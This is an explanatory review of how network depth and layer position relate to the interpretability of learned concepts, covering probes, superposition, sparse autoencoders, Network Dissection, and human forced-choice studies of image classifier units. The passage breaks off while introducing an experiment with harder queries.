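# Network Depth and the Interpretability of Learned Concepts, with and without Human Labels

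## Layers, concepts and how legibility is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Engineers choose the shape of the stack and the training procedure, and training sets the numerical weights. Nobody decides what the numbers passed between layers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and much of their work involves looking inside the layers for concepts, which are recurring patterns in the data that a person can recognise, like fur, a car wheel, the name of a city or a pinned knight in chess.

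Researchers have long expected the legibility of a network's concepts to vary with depth. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found edge detectors near the input and responses to more complex patterns further in. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places this result near the start of modern work on network internals. Researchers still disagree about whether depth makes concepts easier or harder to read. They also disagree about whether people should name the concepts in advance and collect examples of them, or an algorithm should extract concepts from the network to be named later. Some of the disagreement arises because "depth" has two meanings, and some because measures of legibility score different things.

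### Layers, activations and units

A neuron, the basic part of a network, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same input, and the next layer takes their outputs as its input. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, so each input can be pictured as a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. In this field, "directions" and "regions" are directions and regions in that space.

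A unit is a single neuron or, in image networks, a single channel. A convolutional network runs the same small pattern detector over every patch of a picture, and a channel is the map of that detector's outputs. Language models mostly use another design, the transformer, in which each layer adds something to a running total called the residual stream:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

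Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately.

### Two meanings of depth

Total depth is the number of layers in a network, and layer position is where a layer sits between the input and the output. The claim that deeper layers are more interpretable is about position, while the claim that deeper networks are more interpretable is about total depth. A study can support one of these claims without showing whether the other is true.

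Some of the clearest evidence on the effect of a layer's position comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on one layer's activations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear probes, which predict class probabilities as softmax(W h_k + b). Here h_k is the activations of layer k, W and b are weights that the probe learns, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. They trained one probe after each of the sixteen blocks of ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier, to predict the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The error on held-out images fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, with only one increase between blocks, from 0.76 to 0.77.

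The later blocks make the label easier to read out with a simple tool, but they add no information about the photograph. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so at best it preserves what was there. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside a hexadecimal printout of the same lion. The printout holds more information, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

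The curve is weak evidence about concepts such as wheels or fur. Training pushes the network to separate exactly these thousand classes at its last layer, so some improvement towards the end is expected. All sixteen readings also come from one network, so they cannot show whether a classifier of 152 layers would be more legible than one of 50.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, put both kinds of depth into one formula. Their measure concerns how consistently a network encodes a concept. Take objects that vary in shape and colour. In a layer's activation space, draw the arrow from the average red circle to the average red square, then the arrow from the average blue circle to the average blue square. The cosine of the angle between the arrows, α, equals 1 when the network encodes shape in the same direction whatever the colour. The higher α is, the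 better a probe that learned shape from red objects works on blue ones. In a network with L hidden layers, α at layer ℓ obeys

artanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) · artanh α_input + (ℓ/L) · artanh α_L

where artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, stretches out values near 1. Layer position enters as the fraction ℓ/L. Total depth enters again through the last layer's own value: at the end of training, artanh α_L is a weighted average of the same quantity for the raw inputs, with weight 1/(L+1), and for the training targets, with weight L/(L+1).

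An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a network's total depth and a layer's position in it. Suppose the inputs score α = 0.2 and the targets 0.9. The last layer then scores 0.82 in a three-layer network and 0.87 in a nine-layer network, so adding layers makes the last layer more consistent. But layer 3 becomes less consistent, scoring only 0.53 in the nine-layer network against 0.82 in the three-layer one.

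The formula is proved for linear networks, which have no nonlinearities such as ReLU. It predicts that greater total depth helps only when the targets are more consistent than the inputs. Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on pictures of coloured shapes, and the results roughly matched the formula. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the last layer's α rose with total depth, and within an eight-layer network α rose from early layers to late ones. They also proved that, in very wide layers, two families of nonlinear function cannot increase a positive α and generally reduce it. α can therefore be higher when measured just before a layer's ReLU than just after it.

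Language models give another reason to state a layer's position as a fraction of total depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at similar relative depths matched best, so a layer halfway up the smaller model best predicted a layer halfway up the larger one. They conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more and smaller steps. If so, layer 20 is a different stage of the computation in models of different depths, and extra layers need not add new concepts to interpret. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models that differ in width as well as depth, so it does not isolate the effect of depth.

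### What counts as a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human vocabulary covers. For questions of legibility, it is more useful to define a concept more narrowly, as a pattern that a person can recognise, whether or not it has a name yet.

A network may solve its task without concepts in that narrower sense. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might rely on shape, shoelaces, a fabric texture that people never attend to, or incidental features of the backgrounds. Noise too faint to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which suggests that networks do rely on patterns people ignore. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of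 a network represents a concept. The part must activate when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Common measures of legibility mostly test only the first condition.

The simplest place to find a concept in a network is a single unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, but note that such clean neurons seem rare in large language models. A concept can also lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. How far an activation extends along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. A single unit is a direction that follows an axis, and there is reason to expect concepts to align with axes where a function like ReLU acts on each axis separately. The residual stream has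 no such operation, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to get an equivalent model. Its individual coordinates therefore deserve no special attention.

Other methods look for groups of points. ACE (reviewed in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, 2022) cuts images into segments and clusters the segments' activations, treating each cluster as a concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé, 2022) treats a concept as a region that may include several separate clusters, rather than assuming that all its examples lie in one fixed direction. The concept "vehicle", for example, could cover one cluster of boats and another of trucks. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) offers some evidence that activations do form clusters. It reports that, in a middle block of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, activations for the same word formed compact clusters. The test covered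 ten words, including horse, pony, truck and castle, with fifty prompts per word that differed only in that word. Compact clusters are also compatible with a direction, so this result does not settle which description is better.

This choice affects any conclusion about depth, because a search limited to single units will miss a concept that a layer encodes only in a combination of units.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

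Many units respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has units. A feature here means a direction proposed to represent one concept.

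Take a layer with two units and three features to store, say fur, wheels and lettering. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three can share it by pointing 120 degrees apart:

- fur: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
- lettering: (−0.5, −0.87)

Unit 1 now reacts to all three features, positively to fur and negatively to the others. Unit 2 reacts to wheels and lettering with opposite signs. Neither unit represents a single feature, but we can still recover the features. We can test for fur by multiplying the activations by fur's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. The result is 1 for fur alone and −0.5 for wheels or lettering alone. A ReLU then turns the −0.5 into zero.

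The tests return the wrong values when features occur together. Fur plus wheels gives (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for fur and wheels each return 0.5 instead of 1. All three features together give (0, 0), the same as an input with none of them.

The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with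 the number of dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which units became polysemantic even though the network had enough units for every feature, so a polysemantic unit does not prove that its layer has more features than units.

### Labelled and discovered concepts

People define a labelled concept by choosing a name and collecting examples that do and do not show it. They then check whether a unit matches the labels or a probe can recover them. This gives a clear answer, but only about the concepts they chose. Discovered concepts come from an algorithm that groups or decomposes the activations without labels. A person or another model then interprets the resulting pieces, any of which may be meaningless.

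The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a prominent tool for discovery in language models, is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder weights W_e and biases b_e turn x into f, a list of feature strengths that is usually much longer than x and contains no negative numbers. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_d, then adds everything up with a bias b_d to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

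‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty: the sum of the feature strengths, times a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and a rougher reconstruction. In the example with fur, wheels and lettering, let the three directions serve as both encoder and decoder weights, with biases at zero. An input of pure fur, (1, 0), then yields f = (1, 0, 0) and an exact reconstruction.

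The penalty uses the sum of feature strengths rather than the number of active features, because that number stays the same under most small changes to the weights and so provides no signal for gradient-based training. However, penalising the sum also lowers the strength of features that are plainly present. Later designs address this in various ways. The Top-k SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. An early version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was simpler than the equations above, with no decoder bias and the same weights for encoding and decoding.

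### Yardsticks

Five measures of legibility recur in this research.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with labelled masks | How far the image areas where a unit activates coincide with areas that people marked as showing a concept | Concepts outside the labelled collection |
| Human prediction of activations | How often people who have seen examples can pick the new image that activates a unit more | Whether the unit affects the output |
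| Probe accuracy | How well a small classifier recovers a labelled concept from a layer's activations | Whether the network uses the concept |
| Automated interpretability score | How well a description predicts when a unit or feature activates, as judged by another model | Patterns that the judging model cannot describe |
| Completeness | How well a set of concepts alone suffices to predict the label or the network's output | Whether a person can understand the concepts |

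For the automated score, a language model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description, and uses it to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In one early layer that Cunningham and colleagues studied, a description about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, about actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, worse than no description.

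Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, set out completeness as a ratio:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance)

To calculate the first accuracy, one keeps only each input's scores on the concept directions, learns the best mapping from those scores back to activations, and runs the rest of the network on the result. If the full network reaches 80 per cent, chance is 10 per cent and the concepts alone reach 66 per cent, completeness is 0.8. The ratio does not measure what each concept contributes. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that computes whether the number of ones among m random bits is odd. With all m bits as concepts, completeness is 1. Removing any single bit lowers it to 0, because the remaining bits give no information about the answer. A high value also does not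 imply that the concepts are meaningful, since a set of as many arbitrary directions as the layer has dimensions would normally score 1 too.

Matching individual units to labelled concepts and training a linear probe can give different results for the same layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that every new unit was a mixture of old ones. The number of distinct labelled concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 per cent. A linear probe can perform equally well after such a rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match. The follow-up *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) confirmed that the information stayed usable by retraining AlexNet's upper layers from scratch, which improved by a similar amount whether or not the layer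 below them had been rotated.

Depth can also make the measures disagree, for a related reason. Training favours later layers that separate the output classes, which raises probe accuracy for those classes, but it does not favour patterns with short descriptions. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) argues that in networks built from logical rules, first-layer concepts combine input features directly and are easy to interpret. Each later layer combines earlier combinations, so the definitions become more indirect and the activation patterns more complex. The paper's design stops at two layers.

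The automated scores in Cunningham and colleagues show a similar pattern. In early layers, SAE features were far easier to describe than the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about as easy to describe as features from independent component analysis, an older way of decomposing data, and in the final layer they were barely easier to describe than the alternatives. SAEs may work less well there, or the features may really be more complex. The paper also raises the possibility that late features are best explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure ignores. A low score would then partly reflect the evidence given to the describing model. For example, a feature that reliably promotes a closing bracket is easy to understand from the words it makes more likely, but much harder to guess from the passages that activate it.

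## Image classifiers scored against labelled concepts: Network Dissection

In 2017, Bau and colleagues at MIT published Network Dissection, a method for counting the human concepts in an image classifier. It matches single units with labelled concepts and gives each layer a score. Bau and colleagues used these scores to compare early layers with late ones and shallow networks with deep ones. They found more objects and parts in late layers, and they inferred that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability. The finding about layer position has held up fairly well, but the evidence that deeper networks are more interpretable is much weaker.

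### From activations to a count

The labelled concepts come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), a set of about 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. In most of the images, people had already outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels cover whole images, and every pixel has one of eleven colour names. Broden has 1,197 concepts, each an English word with at least ten example images. A pixel can belong to several concepts, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

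To score a unit, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map, which shows how strongly the unit responds at each place in the image.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed, counting all places in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep only the area above the threshold. This area is the unit's mask.
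4. Compare the mask with the labelled area of every concept, using the intersection over union (IoU).

For unit k and concept c, the formula is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where M_k(x) is the unit's mask on image x, L_c(x) is the area labelled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's category, such as texture. The IoU is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

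A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors. Ten units that all match "dog" add only one to the score. The procedure requires no training and works for any convolutional network. Other researchers later adapted it to networks that process graphs.

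### What a passing score means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels across all the images, the label "car" covers 40,000, and 4,000 pixels lie in both. The union is 10,000 + 40,000 − 4,000 = 46,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 46,000 = 0.087. The unit passes with more than twice the required score, although 60 per cent of its mask lies outside cars and it misses 90 per cent of the car area. It would still have passed with an overlap of about 1,925 pixels.

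The cut-off is this low partly because the mask is small, covering only about 0.5 per cent of the total area. A concept that fills 10 per cent of the area can therefore score at most 0.05, even if the whole mask falls inside it, and a concept that fills more than 12.5 per cent cannot pass. This makes it hard for colours to pass, because eleven colour names share all the pixels. The average colour fills 9 per cent of the area and can score at most 0.055.

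*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer follow-up, shows that the activation threshold affects whether a unit appears to represent something specific or something general. At the usual threshold of 0.5 per cent, one AlexNet unit matches paintings and another matches horses, but at a looser threshold both match "brown". The IoU cut-off matters less for comparing networks, because changing it alters the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable.

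Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, objected to calling such units object detectors. They took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" from each of three classifiers and recorded its response to ImageNet photographs. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but the units missed many buses and responded strongly to many other objects. None of the three met an older criterion, which required the object to appear in at least 75 per cent of the 60 images that most activate a unit. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology.

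A unit can be a poor detector on its own and still matter to the network. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by setting the output of units to zero in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Without the twenty most important units, it fell to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50, yet accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. Units that were important to many kinds of scene also matched labelled concepts more closely than the rest. Unlike the IoU, this evidence addresses Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept, that removing the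 part should change the prediction.

### The layers of AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. Bau and colleagues dissected the convolutional layers of two versions, one trained on the objects of ImageNet and one on Places, which contains photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In both, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in conv5.

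Human raters also checked the labels for the version trained on scenes. Other people had earlier written short descriptions of each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. The raters first decided which units had a valid description, and these counted as interpretable. For each interpretable unit, the raters then saw fifteen images with the strongly activating areas highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those areas. The phrases were either human descriptions or Network Dissection's labels.

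| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours and textures among them | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Objects and parts among them | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

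The acceptance rate for the method's labels rises from 37 per cent in conv1 to 71 per cent in conv5. The rate for human descriptions rises by only nine points, so most of the improvement must come from the method's labels and not from the units. Bau and colleagues give the same explanation for conv1, where Broden's colour and texture words suit only a minority of the units. Some improvement with layer position does not depend on Broden, since people found a valid description for 59 per cent of the units in conv1 and 76 per cent in conv5, but only 49 per cent in conv2.

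Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected VGG-16 using outlines from a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object, instead of Broden's hand-drawn outlines. The last of the thirteen convolutional layers had units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, there were units for fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more kinds of part (25), as one would expect if the network assembles objects from parts.

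They also dissected an image generator, which turns a random list of numbers into a picture of a kitchen. The number of matched objects and parts peaked in the middle of the network. A generator's last layers have to produce pixels, just as a classifier's first layers have to take them as input. Objects are therefore easiest to find in layers far from the pixels, which are late in a classifier but in the middle of this generator.

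### Does total depth raise the count?

To compare whole networks, Bau and colleagues counted the unique detectors in each one's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 (152 layers) came first, followed by VGG-16 (16), GoogLeNet (22) and AlexNet (8). They inferred a benefit of depth from this ranking, although VGG-16 outscored the deeper GoogLeNet. The follow-up added DenseNet-161, which has more layers than ResNet-152 but came second to it.

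The networks also differ in width. AlexNet has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, VGG-16 has 512 and ResNet-152 has 2,048, and each extra unit is another chance to match a new concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* lists the count's tendency to favour large networks as a possible bias of the method. When the follow-up divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 ranked first.

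Bau and colleagues tested width more directly by altering AlexNet. They tripled the units in conv5 from 256 to 768, removed the three layers after it, and connected the averaged output of conv5 straight to the prediction. Accuracy on scenes fell by about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. The count can therefore grow without added depth, though the experiment does not prove that width alone caused the rise, because removing the layers may also have contributed. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, brought no significant gain. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts than that, or more concepts may not help it classify scenes.

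Training methods also affected the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, lowered it significantly while raising accuracy slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Starting from different random weights made little difference. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and still came first, so something else about it must outweigh this effect. That could equally be its depth, its width or its design.

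Training data and task also affected the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than the same designs trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the things in it. Bau and colleagues also examined AlexNets trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. All these differences arose in networks of nearly the same depth.

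The deeper networks in the ranking were also generally more accurate, which further complicates the comparison. Networks with more object detectors tended to provide better features for other classification tasks, though only loosely. On a test of recognising human actions, the best features came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on scenes.

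Isolating the effect of total depth would require training versions of one design that differ only in their number of layers, with the same images and the same number of units in the tested layer. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Later tests with human observers did not find larger models easier to interpret.

### Rotating the units

The rotation experiment mentioned earlier shows that the count measures something narrower than the number of concepts a layer contains. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If so, matching concepts to single units would be arbitrary, and replacing the units with random mixtures of them would not lower the count.

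In a layer with two units, the first might respond to fur with strength f and the second to wheels with strength w. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units with activations (f + w)/√2 and (w − f)/√2. Neither new unit matches fur or wheels, but the rotation loses no information. Subtracting the second activation from the first and dividing by √2 gives f, and adding them and dividing by √2 gives w.

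Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to AlexNet's conv5 in the same way. Let f(x) be the activations of conv5 and g the rest of the network, so that the original output is g(f(x)). If the rotated activations r = Qf(x) are fed to a modified upper part, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), Qᵀ undoes the rotation and the output is exactly the same for every image. The 80 per cent drop in unique detectors therefore came with no loss of accuracy. Partial rotations lowered the count gradually. The follow-up repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets. The count dropped in both, and more steeply in the one trained on scenes, which had more detectors to begin with. In the follow-up's retraining test, accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent on the original activations and to 51.7 per cent on the rotated ones.

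The experiment shows that training aligns concepts with single units to some extent, which supports labelling the units. A deep network could therefore outscore a shallow one just because its concepts line up better with its units. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lowers the count by weakening this alignment, since evening out the scale of the units may let the axes rotate freely during training.

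### Does the word list favour late layers?

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are labelled in Broden, which has 584 words for objects and 468 for scenes, but only 47 for textures and 11 for colours. Units in late layers tend to match objects and scenes, so they have far more words to match than units in early layers. This difference could explain part of the apparent improvement in later layers. More recent methods describe units in more open language, which makes it possible to check whether it does.

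*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced an early example, MILAN, which describes units in free-form text but has to learn how from descriptions written by people. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) doesn't need these examples because it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It scores each of the 20,000 most common English words against each image, then gives a unit the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations.

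Oikarinen and Weng asked crowdworkers to rate these labels for up to 200 random units in each of five layers of two ResNets. Three raters per unit scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the word described the ten images that most activated the unit. In ResNet-50, the average rating was 3.90 in the first layer tested, 3.38 in the fourth and 3.50 in the last. ResNet-18 showed the same dip, with averages of 3.83, 3.33 and 3.71. Randomly chosen words scored 2.61.

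The earliest layer rated best with the larger vocabulary but worst with Broden's words. This supports the suspicion that Broden made early layers look less legible than they are. But ratings based on the top images can be too high. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "zebra" when it probably responded to stripes, and raters who see only striped animals may accept either word. The two networks also rated about equally overall, although one has 50 layers and the other 18. This doesn't suggest that total depth helps, but it is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the networks learned from different images.

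Limited vocabulary may also partly explain the low ratings in the middle layers. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that a single word often cannot express what a middle-layer unit responds to. In their method, Describe-and-Dissect, one model captions the images that activate a unit most, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a description mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the unit. In their user study, these descriptions had their largest advantage over those from older methods in the middle layers.

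Broden's vocabulary causes problems in late layers too. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps the IoU but lets users supply their own list of concepts, which a segmentation model then finds in the images. The paper examines the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify bird species. On ADE20K, a scene collection of the kind that Broden draws on, some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22. Both scores are far above 0.04, although neither concept is useful for classifying birds. In a study with 100 participants, the explanations from the scene collection averaged 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the task, and those from a bird-specific list averaged 4.30.

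Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared the labelling methods with a stricter human test. Earlier raters had seen only the images that activated a unit most, so their ratings could not show whether the description also fit weaker activations, or whether the unit ignored other images that fit the description. The new test estimates the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept over all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Having people label every image would have cost about $600 per description, so the researchers used a model to pick the most informative images and to help correct for rating errors, which cut the cost to 72 cents.

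They tested 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. The average correlations were as follows:

| Method | How it describes a unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | The listed concept that best fits the whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The best match from a word list | 0.16 |
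| MAIA | Free text from a language model that runs experiments on the unit | 0.12 |
| INVERT | The best match among the dataset's class labels | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Free text based on captions | 0.12 |

The best-scoring method chose descriptions from a fixed list, and the two that write free text did no better than the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that free-text descriptions fit the images that activate a unit most too closely, miss the weaker activations, and vary more in quality from unit to unit. Having suitable concepts in the list and considering the full range of activations therefore matter more than using free text. Even the best correlation is low, so a short description leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained, although rating errors probably lower the figures somewhat.

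Network Dissection did not reach the human test. In an automated preliminary round on ResNet-50, it scored 0.12, compared with 0.24 for Linear Explanations. It did far worse on the vision transformer, whose units lack the kind of activation map it requires. The researchers think that Broden lacks the words, such as animal species, needed to describe late units of ImageNet classifiers. If so, a fixed vocabulary favours the layers and training data that suit its words, rather than always favouring late layers, and Broden suits late layers of scene classifiers especially well.

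The comparison covered only late layers, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect that Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on networks trained on scenes. Labelling methods have continued to move away from fixed lists. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a concept, then generates images of it, measures how strongly the unit responds and refines the proposal over several rounds. Repeating the stricter human test on such descriptions at every layer of one network would measure the effect of layer position better than Broden's vocabulary allows.

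## Image classifiers tested on human observers

Network Dissection depends on a list of words, and its 2017 ranking of architectures seemed to favour deeper networks. Legibility can also be measured by testing how well people predict a unit's activations, which requires no such list and doesn't require people to put the pattern into words. Researchers have compared dozens of layers and hundreds of networks this way, at first with human observers and later with an automated substitute. Networks with more layers have not been clearly easier to read. Later layers within a network are a little easier to read on average, but the trend is uneven, and a control experiment from 2026 has raised doubts about the test.

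### The forced-choice task

Borowski and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On one side of the screen, participants usually see nine images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side, nine that activate it least. Two new images, the queries, appear in the middle, one of which activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. Participants have to pick the one that activates it strongly, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

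Suppose the nine strong images show zebras, deckchairs and barber's poles, and the nine weak ones show clear skies. If the queries are a striped shirt and a white plate, most people will pick the shirt. They have understood something about the unit even if they never think of the word "stripes".

The reference images can be photographs or synthetic pictures. An algorithm makes a synthetic picture by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Researchers had long used such pictures to inspect units, so Borowski and colleagues tested how much they help. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references. Both experts and lay people did better with photographs in most layers.

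### Nine models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret. One reason to expect this is that a larger network has more units, so it might rely less on superposition. Another is that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more of the patterns that people use.

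The researchers sampled about 84 units from each of nine models. They drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, because the wide late layers would otherwise have dominated the sample. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. After checks for attention and repeat participation, 76,000 responses remained, from about 30 people per unit.

The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score. The correlation would be 1 if each layer scored higher than the one before.

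| Model | What distinguishes it | Correlation with layer position |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | The oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million weights | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-201 | By far the most layers | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | The baseline for three variants | 0.16 |
| WideResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with wider layers | −0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Trained to resist deliberately misleading images | 0.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Trained on 400 million captioned images | 0.39 |
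| ViT-B | A vision transformer | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | A vision transformer trained on the captioned images | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | A recent convolutional design with 89 million weights | −0.09 |

With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B scored lower than GoogLeNet.

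DenseNet-201 has about nine times as many layers as GoogLeNet, and WideResNet-50 has the same depth as ResNet-50 but wider layers. Neither comparison showed a gain in interpretability, and the extra training data did not help either. The width comparison is fairly clean, but GoogLeNet and DenseNet-201 differ in design as well as depth, so comparing them is a weaker test. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of depth.

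Layer position correlated significantly with legibility only in the two CLIP models, and strongly only in CLIP ViT-B. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to read and earlier ones harder. But the CLIP models also learned from captions instead of class labels, so the training task could equally explain the result. Seven of the nine correlations are positive, which would fit a weak general trend, but the study tested too few units per layer to establish one.

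### Harder queries

The 80 per cent average came from the easiest test the researchers could set, because the queries, like the references, came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations.

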